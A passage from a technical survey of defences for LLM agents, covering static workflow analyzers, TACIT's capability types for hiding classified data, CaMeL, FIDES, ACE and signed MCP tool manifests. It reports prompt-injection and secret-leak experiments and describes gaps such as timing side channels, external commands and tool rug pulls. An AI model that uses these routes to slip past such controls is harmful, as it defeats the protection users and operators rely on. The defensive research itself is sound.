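The analyzer reports the path `find`, `router`, `delete`. It needs to examine each combination of step and state only once, so a workflow with four steps and three states requires at most 12 checks, even if it contains loops.

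Agentproof uses this method for many ordering rules, but its policy language cannot directly express "before". Its sample deployment policy, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, requires approval after the deployment. A single deployment with no approval still passes under the definition in the paper's appendix, because the automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before an approval.

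Agentproof has a separate check for approval before a sensitive action. It removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the workflow can still reach the action. In the clean-up example it can, through the branch for small files. This check and the automaton can give different results. If the developer sends every file through `approve` but adds an arrow from `delete` back to itself for the next file, Agentproof's check passes because the first deletion always follows an approval. The automaton returns to "waiting" after each deletion, so it reports the second one. The policy must specify whether one approval may cover several files.

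Both checks can also pass a workflow that deletes the file after the person has said no. To prevent this, the automaton would have to change state only on the branch for "yes". In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies human steps by the word "human" in their names, so it would misclassify `ask_manager` as a model call and could misclassify `human_readable_summary` as an approval.

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 steps each. They had planted structural defects in five of the workflows, and Agentproof found them all. Ten workflows had no human step, but some of those tasks were harmless enough not to need one. They also compared the static check with ten random simulated runs of each workflow, and the check caught a missing review of an email draft that the runs did not. These results show that the method works on small examples,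 but they give little evidence of how common such faults are. Xavier and colleagues also didn't measure how often Agentproof warns about paths that no run can take.

### AgentFlow's dependency graphs

AgentFlow recovers three linked graphs from an agent's source code. One shows which prompts, models, tools and memories belong to each agent, another shows the orders in which agents and tools can run, and the third shows where data can go. It builds them by recognising 143 constructs from five frameworks.

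In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand its task to a second agent, which can send email after approval. The two agents also share a memory. The graphs show that the research agent can trigger an email through the second agent, subject to approval. A list of each agent's tools wouldn't show this path, because the research agent has no email tool of its own.

Wang and colleagues used the graphs to look for data-flow risks, in which text from a prompt can reach the arguments of a powerful tool. They analyzed 5,399 programs from GitHub and found 4,357 such paths in 238 of them. In an apparently random sample of 100 reports, 73 were correct. Most of the 27 false alarms came from misjudging how powerful the tool was. Thirteen involved file operations that didn't write or delete anything, seven involved read-only database queries, and five involved restricted calculators. Accurate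 effect classes in manifests would have helped with at least the 20 file and database cases.

A review of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report also found nine missed risks. The causes included tools that the program attaches only at runtime and custom wrappers around commands. The median analysis took 14 seconds, far longer than the 0.7 seconds for APSIS but still practical for a check before deployment.

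### Loops without an effective limit

*When Agents Do Not Stop* describes IAL-Scan, which looks for loops that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. It builds a graph of model calls, tool calls, state changes and handoffs, looks for cycles, and checks whether a limit covers the whole of each cycle. For example, a limit on an inner agent doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent repeatedly.

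IAL-Scan doesn't count a loop exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output. In one confirmed case, a program keeps calling a model until a reply contains no web search request, with no other limit on the loop, and adds each search result to the next input. In another, an NVIDIA assistant calls the model again with a longer input whenever it returns an empty reply. A simple reachability check would find an exit in both loops and could pass them.

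IAL-Scan's static analysis of 6,549 repositories produced 340 candidate faults, and a language model discarded all but 74. Two researchers read the code and confirmed 68 of these (92%) as real faults, in 47 projects. Only about one in five of the static analysis candidates were confirmed, so the 92% precision depends on the language model's filtering.

That filtering is less stable than the analysis. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, the model kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed faults, and three other models kept between 41 and 54. A team that uses such a filter to block deployments could get a different result from the same code on the next run. The team could instead keep all 340 warnings, but it would then have many more to review.

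IAL-Scan also missed at least seven faults, which the researchers found by checking warnings from two other methods based on language models. It may have missed more, because the manual review covered only the 74 remaining reports and the other methods' warnings. A real fault among the 266 discarded candidates could have gone unnoticed.

### Preconditions and postconditions

Even when a workflow's steps are connected correctly and its loops are limited, it can fail because a step lacks information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) gives every step a precondition, which must hold before the step starts, and a postcondition, which should hold when it ends. It then uses Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs, to check whether the initial inputs and earlier steps establish each precondition.

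In one example, a workflow for fixing software ends with a step called `verify_fix`, whose instructions refer to evidence from an earlier step. But each step runs in isolation, without access to the earlier conversation, so the evidence never reaches `verify_fix`. Its precondition fails even though the steps are in the right order.

The check assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model does what the postcondition specifies. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*, and it lets a proof about the workflow treat each model call as a reliable component. However, their formula for it is weaker and guarantees only that some result satisfying the postcondition exists, so the step can succeed but may not. A safety guarantee would need every possible result to satisfy the postcondition, and prompt injection can produce results that don't. Lean4Agent therefore also checks postconditions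 against records of actual runs.

The conditions also have to be written, and Lean4Agent has a language model derive them from the instructions. A manual review of 1,460 conditions in 12 workflows found 36 errors (2.5%), and correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. This error rate is surprisingly low compared with a benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies. In that benchmark, only 25% to 34% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though a single condition is probably much easier to get right than a whole planning problem.

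To test whether the check predicts success, Wang and colleagues had a model write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly selected three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard programming problems, the workflows that passed the check solved an average of 58%, and those that failed it solved 43%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the averages were 37% and 28%.

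The difference appeared with all five models, but they ran the same few workflows, so other qualities of those workflows could partly explain it. If six workflows differed only by chance, the three that passed would still take the top three places one time in 20. Some of the conditions also reflect a view about good working methods, such as the one that requires the agent to judge the answers to a multiple-choice question independently. A workflow that violates that condition may get worse results without being unsafe.

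### Five analyzers, five properties

| Analyzer | What it checks | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| APSIS | Twelve patterns of faulty wiring | Correct rules for how each framework runs steps and merges data |
| Agentproof | Dead ends, exits and the order of steps | Correct recognition of tools and human steps |
| AgentFlow | Paths from prompts to powerful tools | A correct list of dangerous tools |
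| IAL-Scan | Costly loops without an effective limit | Correct recognition of limits, and the model's filtering |
| Lean4Agent | Whether each step has what it needs | Correct conditions and model steps that fulfil them |

A workflow can pass one of these checks and fail another. The research workflow at the start of this section has its steps in the intended order and could satisfy every precondition, but it never ends. Another workflow might end but send untrusted text to a powerful tool.

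The precision figures don't show which analyzer is best because they were measured on different kinds of samples. APSIS's 91% comes from a test set in which half the workflows were buggy, IAL-Scan's 92% from filtered reports about real projects, and AgentFlow's 73% from a sample of its reports. None of the five papers compares its analyzer with any of the others. In the wider field, Dantas and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims they examined, because each rested on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

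Several of the papers can claim to be first only because they define their subjects differently. Chen and colleagues, who present APSIS, write that they know of no existing tool that checks an agent workflow's logic before it runs. Taken literally, this overlooks Agentproof, which appeared in March 2026 and already checked workflows from four frameworks for dead ends and endless loops. APSIS does go further, with rules for shared channels and other behavior that the workflow graph's arrows don't show. AgentFlow claims to be the first to recover dependencies between an agent's parts, and Lean4Agent claims to be the first to use a language as expressive as Lean. IAL-Scan cites Agentproof and limits its claim to costly loops.

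## Can a program that the model writes be checked before it runs?

The analyzers described so far need a workflow that a developer has already written, but many requests don't fit an existing workflow. For example, a user may ask an agent to compare this year's contracts with last year's and list the clauses that changed. A free loop, in which the model chooses each step as it runs, could handle this request but would leave an analyzer little to check.

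Alternatively, the model can write a short program for the request, and an analyzer can check that program before the first tool call. If the programming language records effects in its types, an ordinary compiler can check the program. The compiler rejects a program with a forbidden effect and prints an error message, which the model can use to correct the program.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which checks model-written programs before they run, using the general-purpose language Scala 3. TACIT is an MCP server, so existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it without modification. The agent sends a snippet of Scala as the argument of a tool call. TACIT compiles the snippet, runs it only if it compiles, and returns either the output or the compiler's errors.

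### Capabilities recorded in types

A capability is a value that a program must hold to perform a given effect. TACIT has one for reading and writing files, one for contacting hosts, one for starting other programs, and one for printing. A snippet can't create its own capabilities and has to get them from TACIT's library.

Capabilities date from the 1960s, but most systems check them only while a program runs. Scala's capture checking, an experimental compiler feature, also records them in types. For example, a function that takes a text, returns nothing and may write to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces hold the capture set, an over-approximation of the capabilities the function can use. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is called pure, because it can't use any capability. The compiler applies this rule:

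*A function with capture set C fits where the program expects capture set D only if C ⊆ D.*

TACIT uses the rule to protect private data. When a snippet reads a file from a folder marked as classified, it gets the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. Its most important operation is `map`:

```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies the function `f` to the hidden value and wraps the result again. The plain arrow in `T -> U` means that `f` must be pure. The compiler accepts this snippet, which counts the characters in a contract:

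```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  val size = contract.map(text => text.length)
  println(size)
}
```

Finding the length of a text requires no capability, so the function has the pure type `String -> Int`. The last line prints `Classified(****)` in the output that the model reads, while the user sees the actual number on a separate channel.

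The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  contract.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Here `println` needs the printing capability, which we can call `io`, so the function passed to `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit`. But `map` requires `String -> Unit`. The set {io} is not a subset of the empty set, so the snippet doesn't compile, and TACIT never opens the file. In the experiments, the compiler rejected two programs for the same reason: one tried to print a GitHub key in this way, and the other tried to write classified text to an ordinary file.

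Label propagation follows data through a workflow, whereas capture checking limits which code may touch the data. Capture checking also handles implicit flows. In the earlier example of a message posted only if private mail mentions layoffs, the model's answer would be a `Classified[Boolean]`, which an `if` outside the wrapper can't take because it accepts only an ordinary Boolean. The program could use `if` inside `map`, but it couldn't post anything from there.

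### File access that ends with its block

The function `requestFileSystem` creates a file capability, runs a block of code with it, and ends the access when the block returns. A snippet might try to keep the access by returning something that still contains the capability:

```scala
val reports = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  access("/data/reports").children
}
```

This would return a list of file handles. Each handle can read its file, so its type includes the capability that the block received. But `reports` exists outside the block, where that capability has no meaning, so the returned value's type can't include it and the compiler rejects the snippet. The compiler would accept a version that returns only the file names, because names alone don't give access to the files.

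The compiler doesn't check the path itself, since a program may compute it from other values. Instead, the library rejects paths outside the requested folder during the run, along with hosts and commands that aren't on the current block's list. TACIT's protection is therefore partly static and partly enforced at run time.

### Summarizing text that the agent may not read

A pure function can count characters or compare two texts, but summarizing a contract requires a language model. TACIT treats the cloud model that runs the agent as untrusted, so this model must never see the contract. The library's `chat` function therefore passes classified text to a trusted local model and wraps the answer.

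For the contract request, the cloud model can write a program that reads the files, computes the differences inside the wrapper, has the local model summarize them, and saves the summary in a classified file. The user can read the summary, but the cloud model receives neither the summary nor the contracts. This is a form of the Dual LLM pattern in which the compiler enforces the separation between the models.

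The wrapper also persists throughout a conversation. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the cloud model can write a program that computes the length without revealing it to the model.

### What has to be trusted

Odersky and colleagues assume that the cloud model may be fully hostile. They also distrust the code it writes and any text from files, tools or the web. The guarantee still depends on several other components:

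- The Scala compiler must apply capture checking correctly. It must also enforce "safe mode", which bans type casts, reflection and other features that could hide a capability.
- TACIT's library, about 1,000 lines of code, must declare its effects correctly. The same applies to any other module whose programmer has marked it as safe, because the compiler then skips the safe-mode restrictions.
- The runtime must execute the compiled program faithfully.
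- The local model and the service that runs it must keep classified text private, because they receive it unwrapped.

Computer-checked proofs cover the basic type system behind capture checking, but there is no such proof yet that safe mode delivers everything TACIT needs.

The compiler's check depends on the library declaring correctly which capabilities its functions use. The `chat` function, for example, is typed as using no capability, although it sends text to a model. This is safe only if the model's service keeps no record that a later request could reveal. If the declaration is wrong, the compiler could approve a program that leaks, as could happen with an inaccurate manifest.

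Whoever installs TACIT must also mark the right folders as classified and make sure the agent has no other way to reach them. A coding agent that keeps its own file-reading tool could bypass TACIT.

### The wrapper in 131 trials

To test the wrapper, Odersky and colleagues gave an agent a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user made a malicious request. Five of these requests asked for secrets directly, and six used a pretext such as an emergency change of credentials. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

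| | Secrets wrapped | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trials without a leak | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, trials without a leak | 100% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the wrapper, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Ten of the 13 leaks came from malicious requests, although those made up only 22 of the 262 trials. The other three came from injections, all with MiniMax. The experiment is therefore better evidence about users who ask for secrets than about injected text, which rarely worked even when the secrets were unprotected.

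On their own, 131 trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of about 2%. The compiler's rule is a stronger argument for TACIT because it covers every program a model might submit. The trials mainly check that the implementation has no obvious flaw.

The wrapper did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The large difference for Claude shouldn't be credited to types, because without the wrapper Claude often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

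### How well models write restricted Scala

Models' training data contains little Scala with capture checking, so having agents write it could have made them much less capable. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They compared ordinary tool calls with Scala programs for three models, averaging the results over 10 runs per task. The Scala version did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearly typed results and useful compiler errors.

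On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 43.3% with its usual tools and 41.7% with TACIT, a difference of five bugs. It may have fixed fewer with TACIT because fixing bugs involves many shell commands, which are less natural to write through TACIT's library.

Compiler errors were rare on τ²-bench. Depending on the model and domain, 0.3% to 7.9% of snippets needed another attempt, and those needed 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average. Typical mistakes, such as forgetting that a value might be missing, had nothing to do with security. Checking a snippet usually took less than a second.

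These results show that models can write the required Scala, but they don't measure how hiding data from the agent affects its performance. The airline and shop tools return values without the `Classified` wrapper, so the agent can read everything it needs.

### Timing and external commands

TACIT doesn't prevent leaks through timing. A pure function can take longer when a secret begins with "A" than when it doesn't, and an agent that observes the delay learns one bit. Repeating this with other questions could reveal more. Whether a program finishes can reveal information in the same way.

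Errors can also leak classified data, because an error message can contain the value that caused it. Safe mode can't rule out errors such as division by zero, so TACIT catches them while the program runs and hides their details if they involve classified data.

External commands are a larger gap. If a snippet starts another program, that program runs outside Scala and the compiler can't track its effects, so the protection depends on which commands are allowed. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

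### Programs written one piece at a time

In TACIT, the function passed to `map` is fixed before the local model has read the text. A program for reviewing contracts therefore can't easily adapt to an unexpected clause. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, address this by letting a program ask for more code while it runs. A call to `agent` leaves a gap that a model fills when execution gets there:

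```scala
val findings = topics.map(t => agent[String](s"Research $t"))
val report: String = agent("Write a report from the findings")
```

For each call, the model receives the task, the expected type, the surrounding code and the available names. The compiler then checks the new code as if a developer had written it at that point. It rejects unknown tools, wrong arguments and results of the wrong type, and LACUNA returns the errors to the model for another attempt. The new code may itself contain calls to `agent`.

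If the compiler rejects a piece of code, none of it runs. In one example, the model was asked to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code would have changed the balance correctly but returned a sentence instead of a number, so the compiler rejected it and the balance stayed at 100. An ordinary Python program could have changed the balance before the error appeared.

This protection covers only one piece of the program at a time. Suppose an accepted piece sends an email and then calls `agent` again. If the model can't produce acceptable code for that call, the program fails after it has sent the email.

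Most of the program's steps don't exist yet, so nobody can list them in advance. But with capture checking turned on, the capabilities available at each gap limit what any code written there can do. For example, code in a gap without a network capability can't send data out. Inside `map`, LACUNA can also have a trusted local model read the classified text and then write code, which the compiler still requires to be pure.

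LACUNA's flexibility seems to reduce performance. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That is a difference of about 55 tasks, though Zhao and colleagues call the results "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% without it. TACIT's better results on this benchmark came from different models and a different setup, so they don't show that LACUNA's design caused its lower scores.

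Rejection rates also varied much more than with TACIT. The compiler rejected 8.6% of DeepSeek's code on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, and 22.4% on the shop tasks in τ²-bench. It rejected 3.2% of Gemini's code on the shop tasks but 89% on the telecom tasks, where most turns made no progress. When a model writes poor Scala, the check still keeps bad code from running, but the user may get nothing done.

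Pact, a language presented in June 2026, checks each piece of a model's output against the surrounding program when the model produces it. These pieces can be code, new types, workflows to run as subroutines, or policies that restrict later steps. A recovery mechanism helps long tasks continue after a failure. Pact used almost two thirds fewer output tokens than programs that rely on assertions, and took half the time. Its developers have also formally verified some of its safety properties.

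In LACUNA, the surrounding program sets the limits on new code, while in Pact the model can write some of the limits itself. If the limits the model writes can only add restrictions, a manipulated model could block useful steps but not give itself new permissions.

### What CaMeL, FIDES and ACE check, and when

Three systems from 2025 also put fixed rules between a model and its tools, but they differ in which checks they run before execution and which they run during it.

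Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a concrete version of the Dual LLM pattern. A planning model writes a program in restricted Python without seeing untrusted data. CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program, labels each value by its origin and checks the policy when the program calls a tool. CaMeL doesn't analyze the program's data flows before the program runs.

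*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that even restricted Python is hard to analyze in advance because of features such as dynamic types and exceptions. It recommends a new language with bounded loops and simple conditions, similar to the declarative workflow files discussed earlier. TACIT instead keeps almost all of Scala and relies on its types.

FIDES has no program to check, because the model chooses one tool call at a time. People set the labels and policies before execution, and FIDES checks the policy immediately before every tool call. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so someone who sees the sequence of calls may still infer something private.

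Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in mail, messages, files and web pages. Without policy checks, a basic agent carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out 21. With the checks, neither carried out any, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged or the policy allowed. The policy checks therefore matter more for security than the rest of the design. But they also halved the share of tasks that the basic agent completed when there were no attacks, from an average of 84% across the four environments to 42%. FIDES with the checks completed 50%, and it did better with o1, a stronger model.

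*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) checks the most before execution. A model first writes a complete plan from the user's request alone, without seeing which tools are installed. The plan uses invented tools such as `DocumentLoader`, and another step matches these to real ones. A malicious tool description therefore can't make the planner leave out a competitor's tool.

ACE then follows labels through the whole plan and rejects forbidden flows. In one example, a loop sends the variable `a` over the network and then loads bank details into `a`, so the second round would send the bank details. ACE detects this leak by analyzing the loop repeatedly. During execution, ACE runs each tool in its own container, checks the types of inputs and outputs, and stops tools that use too many resources.

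ACE blocked all attacks in 1,054 test cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, because its design keeps text returned by tools out of the planner's prompt. Its best configuration completed 75.2% of the tasks. Users must label every data source, including their own requests, and ACE can't detect a leak from a source they forgot to label.

| System | Check before execution | Check during execution |
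|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Types and capabilities in each snippet | Paths, hosts, commands and errors |
| LACUNA | Types and, optionally, capabilities in each piece | Limits on nested calls |
| CaMeL | No analysis of data flows | Labels and policy at tool calls |
| FIDES | None, since there is no program | Labels and policy before each tool call |
| ACE | All data flows in the complete plan | Isolation, data types and resource use |

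### The cost of protection on AgentDojo

AgentDojo also allows a rough comparison of CaMeL, TACIT and LACUNA. The table gives the share of user tasks completed in each of the benchmark's four environments, and the number of successful attacks in about 950 trials per row.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
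| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion as comparable to CaMeL's. This is fair with Gemini, except in the travel environment, where CaMeL scored very low. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four environments, and in the workspace environment the gap was 28.5 percentage points.

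TACIT's strong security result here may come more from hiding text from the agent's main model than from pure functions. Tools that return mail, messages or web pages wrap them in `Classified`, so the main model never reads the injected instructions. The prompt for this test also includes a warning that side effects inside `map` run immediately, which suggests that the compiler didn't treat every tool call there as an effect.

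LACUNA completed more tasks than TACIT in seven of the eight comparisons but allowed more attacks with Gemini. Zhao and colleagues point out that the compiler can't stop a manipulated model from misusing a capability that the task needs.

TACIT's only recorded failure is less serious than it looks. A user asked the agent to book one hotel, and an attacker had placed a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

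### Permitted actions and wrong answers

`cancelReservation`, one of the airline tools in τ²-bench, takes a reservation number and returns a reservation. A manipulated model can write a program that cancels the wrong customer's flight, and the compiler will accept it because the number has the right type. To prevent this, a developer would have to give the program a tool that can cancel only the current customer's reservations.

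As with λ_A, types don't catch false text. If a hidden instruction in a contract makes the local model leave out the penalty clause, TACIT can still keep the summary from reaching the cloud model, but its types don't distinguish a false summary from a true one. For the same reason, an injected email can make FIDES produce an empty summary without breaking its policy.

LACUNA has the model write new code only when the compiler rejects the old code, so a program that does the wrong calculation still runs on the first attempt if its types are correct.

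Zhao and colleagues suggest using more precise types, such as a number within a fixed range or a list of a certain length. Such types could catch a refund larger than the original payment. But somebody has to state the required property precisely, which is much easier for a limit on a refund than for "this summary leaves out nothing important." For properties like the second, people still have to review the result or test it against known answers.

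## What does a signature on a manifest prove?

The checks described so far depend on the manifests the analyzer read, and a publisher can replace those manifests after a workflow has passed. A digital signature lets a client, the program that connects an agent to its tools, check who issued a manifest and whether anyone has altered it since. The client must also remember which manifest its user approved, because the publisher can sign a replacement too.

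### Six steps from manifest to approval

1. The publisher converts the manifest M into a standard sequence of bytes, c(M).
2. The publisher computes a hash, h = H(c(M)), which is a short fingerprint of those bytes.
3. The publisher signs the hash with a private key: s = Sign(private key, h).
4. Someone the client trusts confirms that the matching public key belongs to this publisher.
5. Before using the tool, the client recomputes h from the manifest it received and runs Verify(public key, h, s).
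6. The client records the version and hash that its user approved.

The first step is necessary because two programs can write the same manifest with different spacing or field order, which would produce different hashes. A standard form for JSON data sorts the fields and removes optional spaces. It usually keeps the order of lists, so the publisher should also sort the list of hosts. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reports false alarms caused by inconsistent handling of spaces. A scanner had stored a hash of every server description it judged, and a later comparison found 781 that no longer matched the official MCP registry. Of these, 34 differed only because the scanner had removed surrounding spaces before hashing and the comparison had not.

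SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash regardless of the manifest's size. Nobody has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so signing the hash is as good as signing the whole manifest.

Without the fourth step, a fraudster could generate a new key pair, write a well-known company's name in a manifest and sign it correctly. This step usually confirms that the signer controls a web domain or an account. For a domain such as `example.com`, it shows that the key belongs to whoever controls the domain, which is useful only if the user has reason to trust `example.com`.

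### Version 1.1 of `post_message`

Suppose a company has approved version 1.0 of `post_message`, and the publisher then adds a host that collects usage statistics. Reduced to four fields, the two manifests look like this in standard form:

```
{"effect":["send"],"network":["chat.example.com"],"tool":"post_message","version":"1.0"}
{"effect":["send"],"network":["chat.example.com","metrics.example.net"],"tool":"post_message","version":"1.1"}
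```

The signature on version 1.1 is valid because the publisher made the change. A client that checks only signatures would accept the new host without notifying anyone, while one that recorded the approved manifest's hash would detect the change and block the tool until someone approves the new manifest. Developers call this version pinning. The client should compare hashes and not only version numbers, because a publisher could add the host and leave the number at 1.0.

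The person who approves the change needs to know how it affects the workflows that use the tool, so the analyzer has to recheck each one. Two of the company's workflows post messages. One posts summaries of public web pages, and the other posts customers' mail in `#support`, which the policy allows because the company already keeps its customer records on `chat.example.com`. The analyzer must now assume that anything in the `text` argument may also reach `metrics.example.net`. The first workflow still passes because it posts only public text, but the second fails because the policy doesn't allow customers' mail to reach an outside statistics service.

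To find the affected workflows, the company can store each analysis result with the hashes of everything it depended on: the workflow, the manifests, the policy and the analyzer. The result stands until one of these changes. If a later version of a manifest only removed a host, the old result would still hold, because the analyzer had already allowed for more hosts than the tool now declares. But removing the label "private" from a tool's output makes the check more lenient, so the client should keep the old label until someone has confirmed the change.

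The company can easily refuse version 1.1 if `post_message` is a package on its own computers, because it can keep running version 1.0. If the tool runs on the publisher's server, the publisher decides which version runs, and the company may have to stop using the tool to avoid version 1.1.

### Valid signatures on bad manifests

| What happens | Does the client notice? |
|---|---|
| Someone alters the manifest after the publisher signed it | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
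| The publisher silently changes the definition | Yes, if the client compares the hash with the approved one |
| Someone presents an older, signed version with a known flaw | Only if the client refuses older versions |
| The publisher signs a false statement | No |
| The publisher runs new server code behind the same manifest | No |
| A thief signs a new manifest with a stolen key | The hash changes, but the manifest appears to come from the publisher |
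| The publisher declares far more than the tool needs | No, and the declaration may even be true |

If someone steals a publisher's signing key, a user who trusts the publisher will probably approve the thief's manifest as a routine update. A public log of signed manifests would help, because the publisher could find an entry it never signed and revoke the key. A genuine manifest can still be too broad. If it declares "any host" for `post_message`, the analyzer warns about every workflow that posts private data, and users may switch the check off.

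If a manifest contains a false statement or the server runs new code, the signature helps only by recording who made the claim. Detecting either problem requires comparing the manifest with the tool's code or behavior.

### ETDI and its own example

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed signed tool definitions for MCP, under the name Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The publisher signs the tool's name, description, schemas, version and required permissions, and must issue a new signed version for any change. Clients could get the public keys with the application, from a trusted key registry or through certificates. In a second variant, an identity provider issues each tool a signed token tied to one version and its permissions, and can later revoke it.

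The published pseudocode follows the six steps above, but it has two weak points. If a definition changes but its version number doesn't, the code logs "tampering" and prompts the user to approve the new content. The signature has already passed verification by then, so the publisher, or someone with the publisher's key, signed two different definitions as the same version. That breaks ETDI's own rule, and rejecting the tool would be safer than prompting the user. If a server presents an older version than the approved one, the code logs a warning and stores the older version as approved, unless a developer adds a stricter rule.

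Bhatt and colleagues designed ETDI partly to prevent "rug pulls", in which a tool turns malicious after the user has approved it. In their example, a wallpaper tool starts to search the user's documents for financial data and upload them, while its version stays at 1.0. ETDI would not necessarily catch this. The publisher changed the code but not the definition, so the hash and signature still match. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the tool's programming interface in the definition, but the interface can stay the same when the code behind it starts stealing files.

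They released demonstration code but reported no measurements, so we don't know how many attacks ETDI would stop or how often it would interrupt users. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), nevertheless counts ETDI among the state-of-the-art defenses.

### Signing every request

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) uses "manifest" differently, to mean a description of a single tool call that a model has requested. It contains the tool's name, its arguments, the access it needs and a time stamp. A program checks the request against the operator's policy and signs it only if every rule holds. Another check verifies the signature before the tool runs, and the system adds the request to a log where later changes can be detected.

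The operator of the agent holds the signing key, so a valid signature proves that this call, in this form, recently passed the operator's own policy check. It provides no evidence about what the tool does. The publisher's signature on the declaration could be combined with the operator's signature on each call that relies on it.

Jamshidi and colleagues tested the system with three language models on synthetic batches of 100 to 50,000 requests, into which they inserted expired, malformed, replayed and unauthorized ones. In four simulated settings, such as a hospital and a bank, the system rejected between 98.7% and 99.4% of the invalid requests, and verification took less than 5 milliseconds on average. They also switched off one component at a time:

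| Configuration | Invalid requests accepted | Replays detected |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 0.8% | 99.1% |
| No signing | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| No time-stamp check | 11.4% | 22.8% |
| No log | 1.9% | 98.5% |
| No standard byte form | 6.7% | 95.2% |

The time-stamp result makes sense, because an old request still has a valid signature when someone resends it. Other numbers are hard to explain. In one setting, the signature check caught only 99.4% of requests with an altered tool name, but a working check should catch practically all of them. Leaving out the standard byte form should make valid requests fail, but here more invalid ones passed.

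Verification succeeded only about 80% of the time, whatever the batch size. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to delays in spreading news of revoked keys. The paper's configuration table still has placeholders, such as "specify actual scheme" for the signature method and "specify number of independent runs". The results suggest that signing each call is fast enough to be practical, but they are weak evidence of how much protection it adds.

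### What MCP and its registry verify

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification has no standard field for a version, hash or signature in tool definitions. Servers should, but aren't required to, announce changes to their tool lists, and only subscribed clients receive these notices. The same release added expiry times and a fixed order to tool lists so that clients can store them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

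A client can still pin tool definitions on its own by hashing each one whenever it fetches the list. The hashes should be separate because Model Context Protocol allows a server to show different tools to users with different permissions. The server could change a tool between the check and the call. A call contains the tool's name and arguments but has no standard field for the approved definition, so the client can't require the server to run that version.

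The official registry, which Model Context Protocol (2025) launched as a preview in September 2025, mainly verifies names. Only someone who logs in to GitHub as `alice` can publish a server whose name begins with `io.github.alice/`, and a company can prove control of its web domain instead. For packages from npm, a large JavaScript registry, the registry checks that the package contains the server's name. A version's registry metadata can't change after release. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces.

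These checks can also fail. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a bug that made the registry skip the ownership check for container images whenever the site hosting them refused requests because of heavy traffic.

Even a correct registry record contains little information about the tools. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026. None contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. `post_message` could therefore add a host without any change to its server's registry record.

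### Agent cards and app directories

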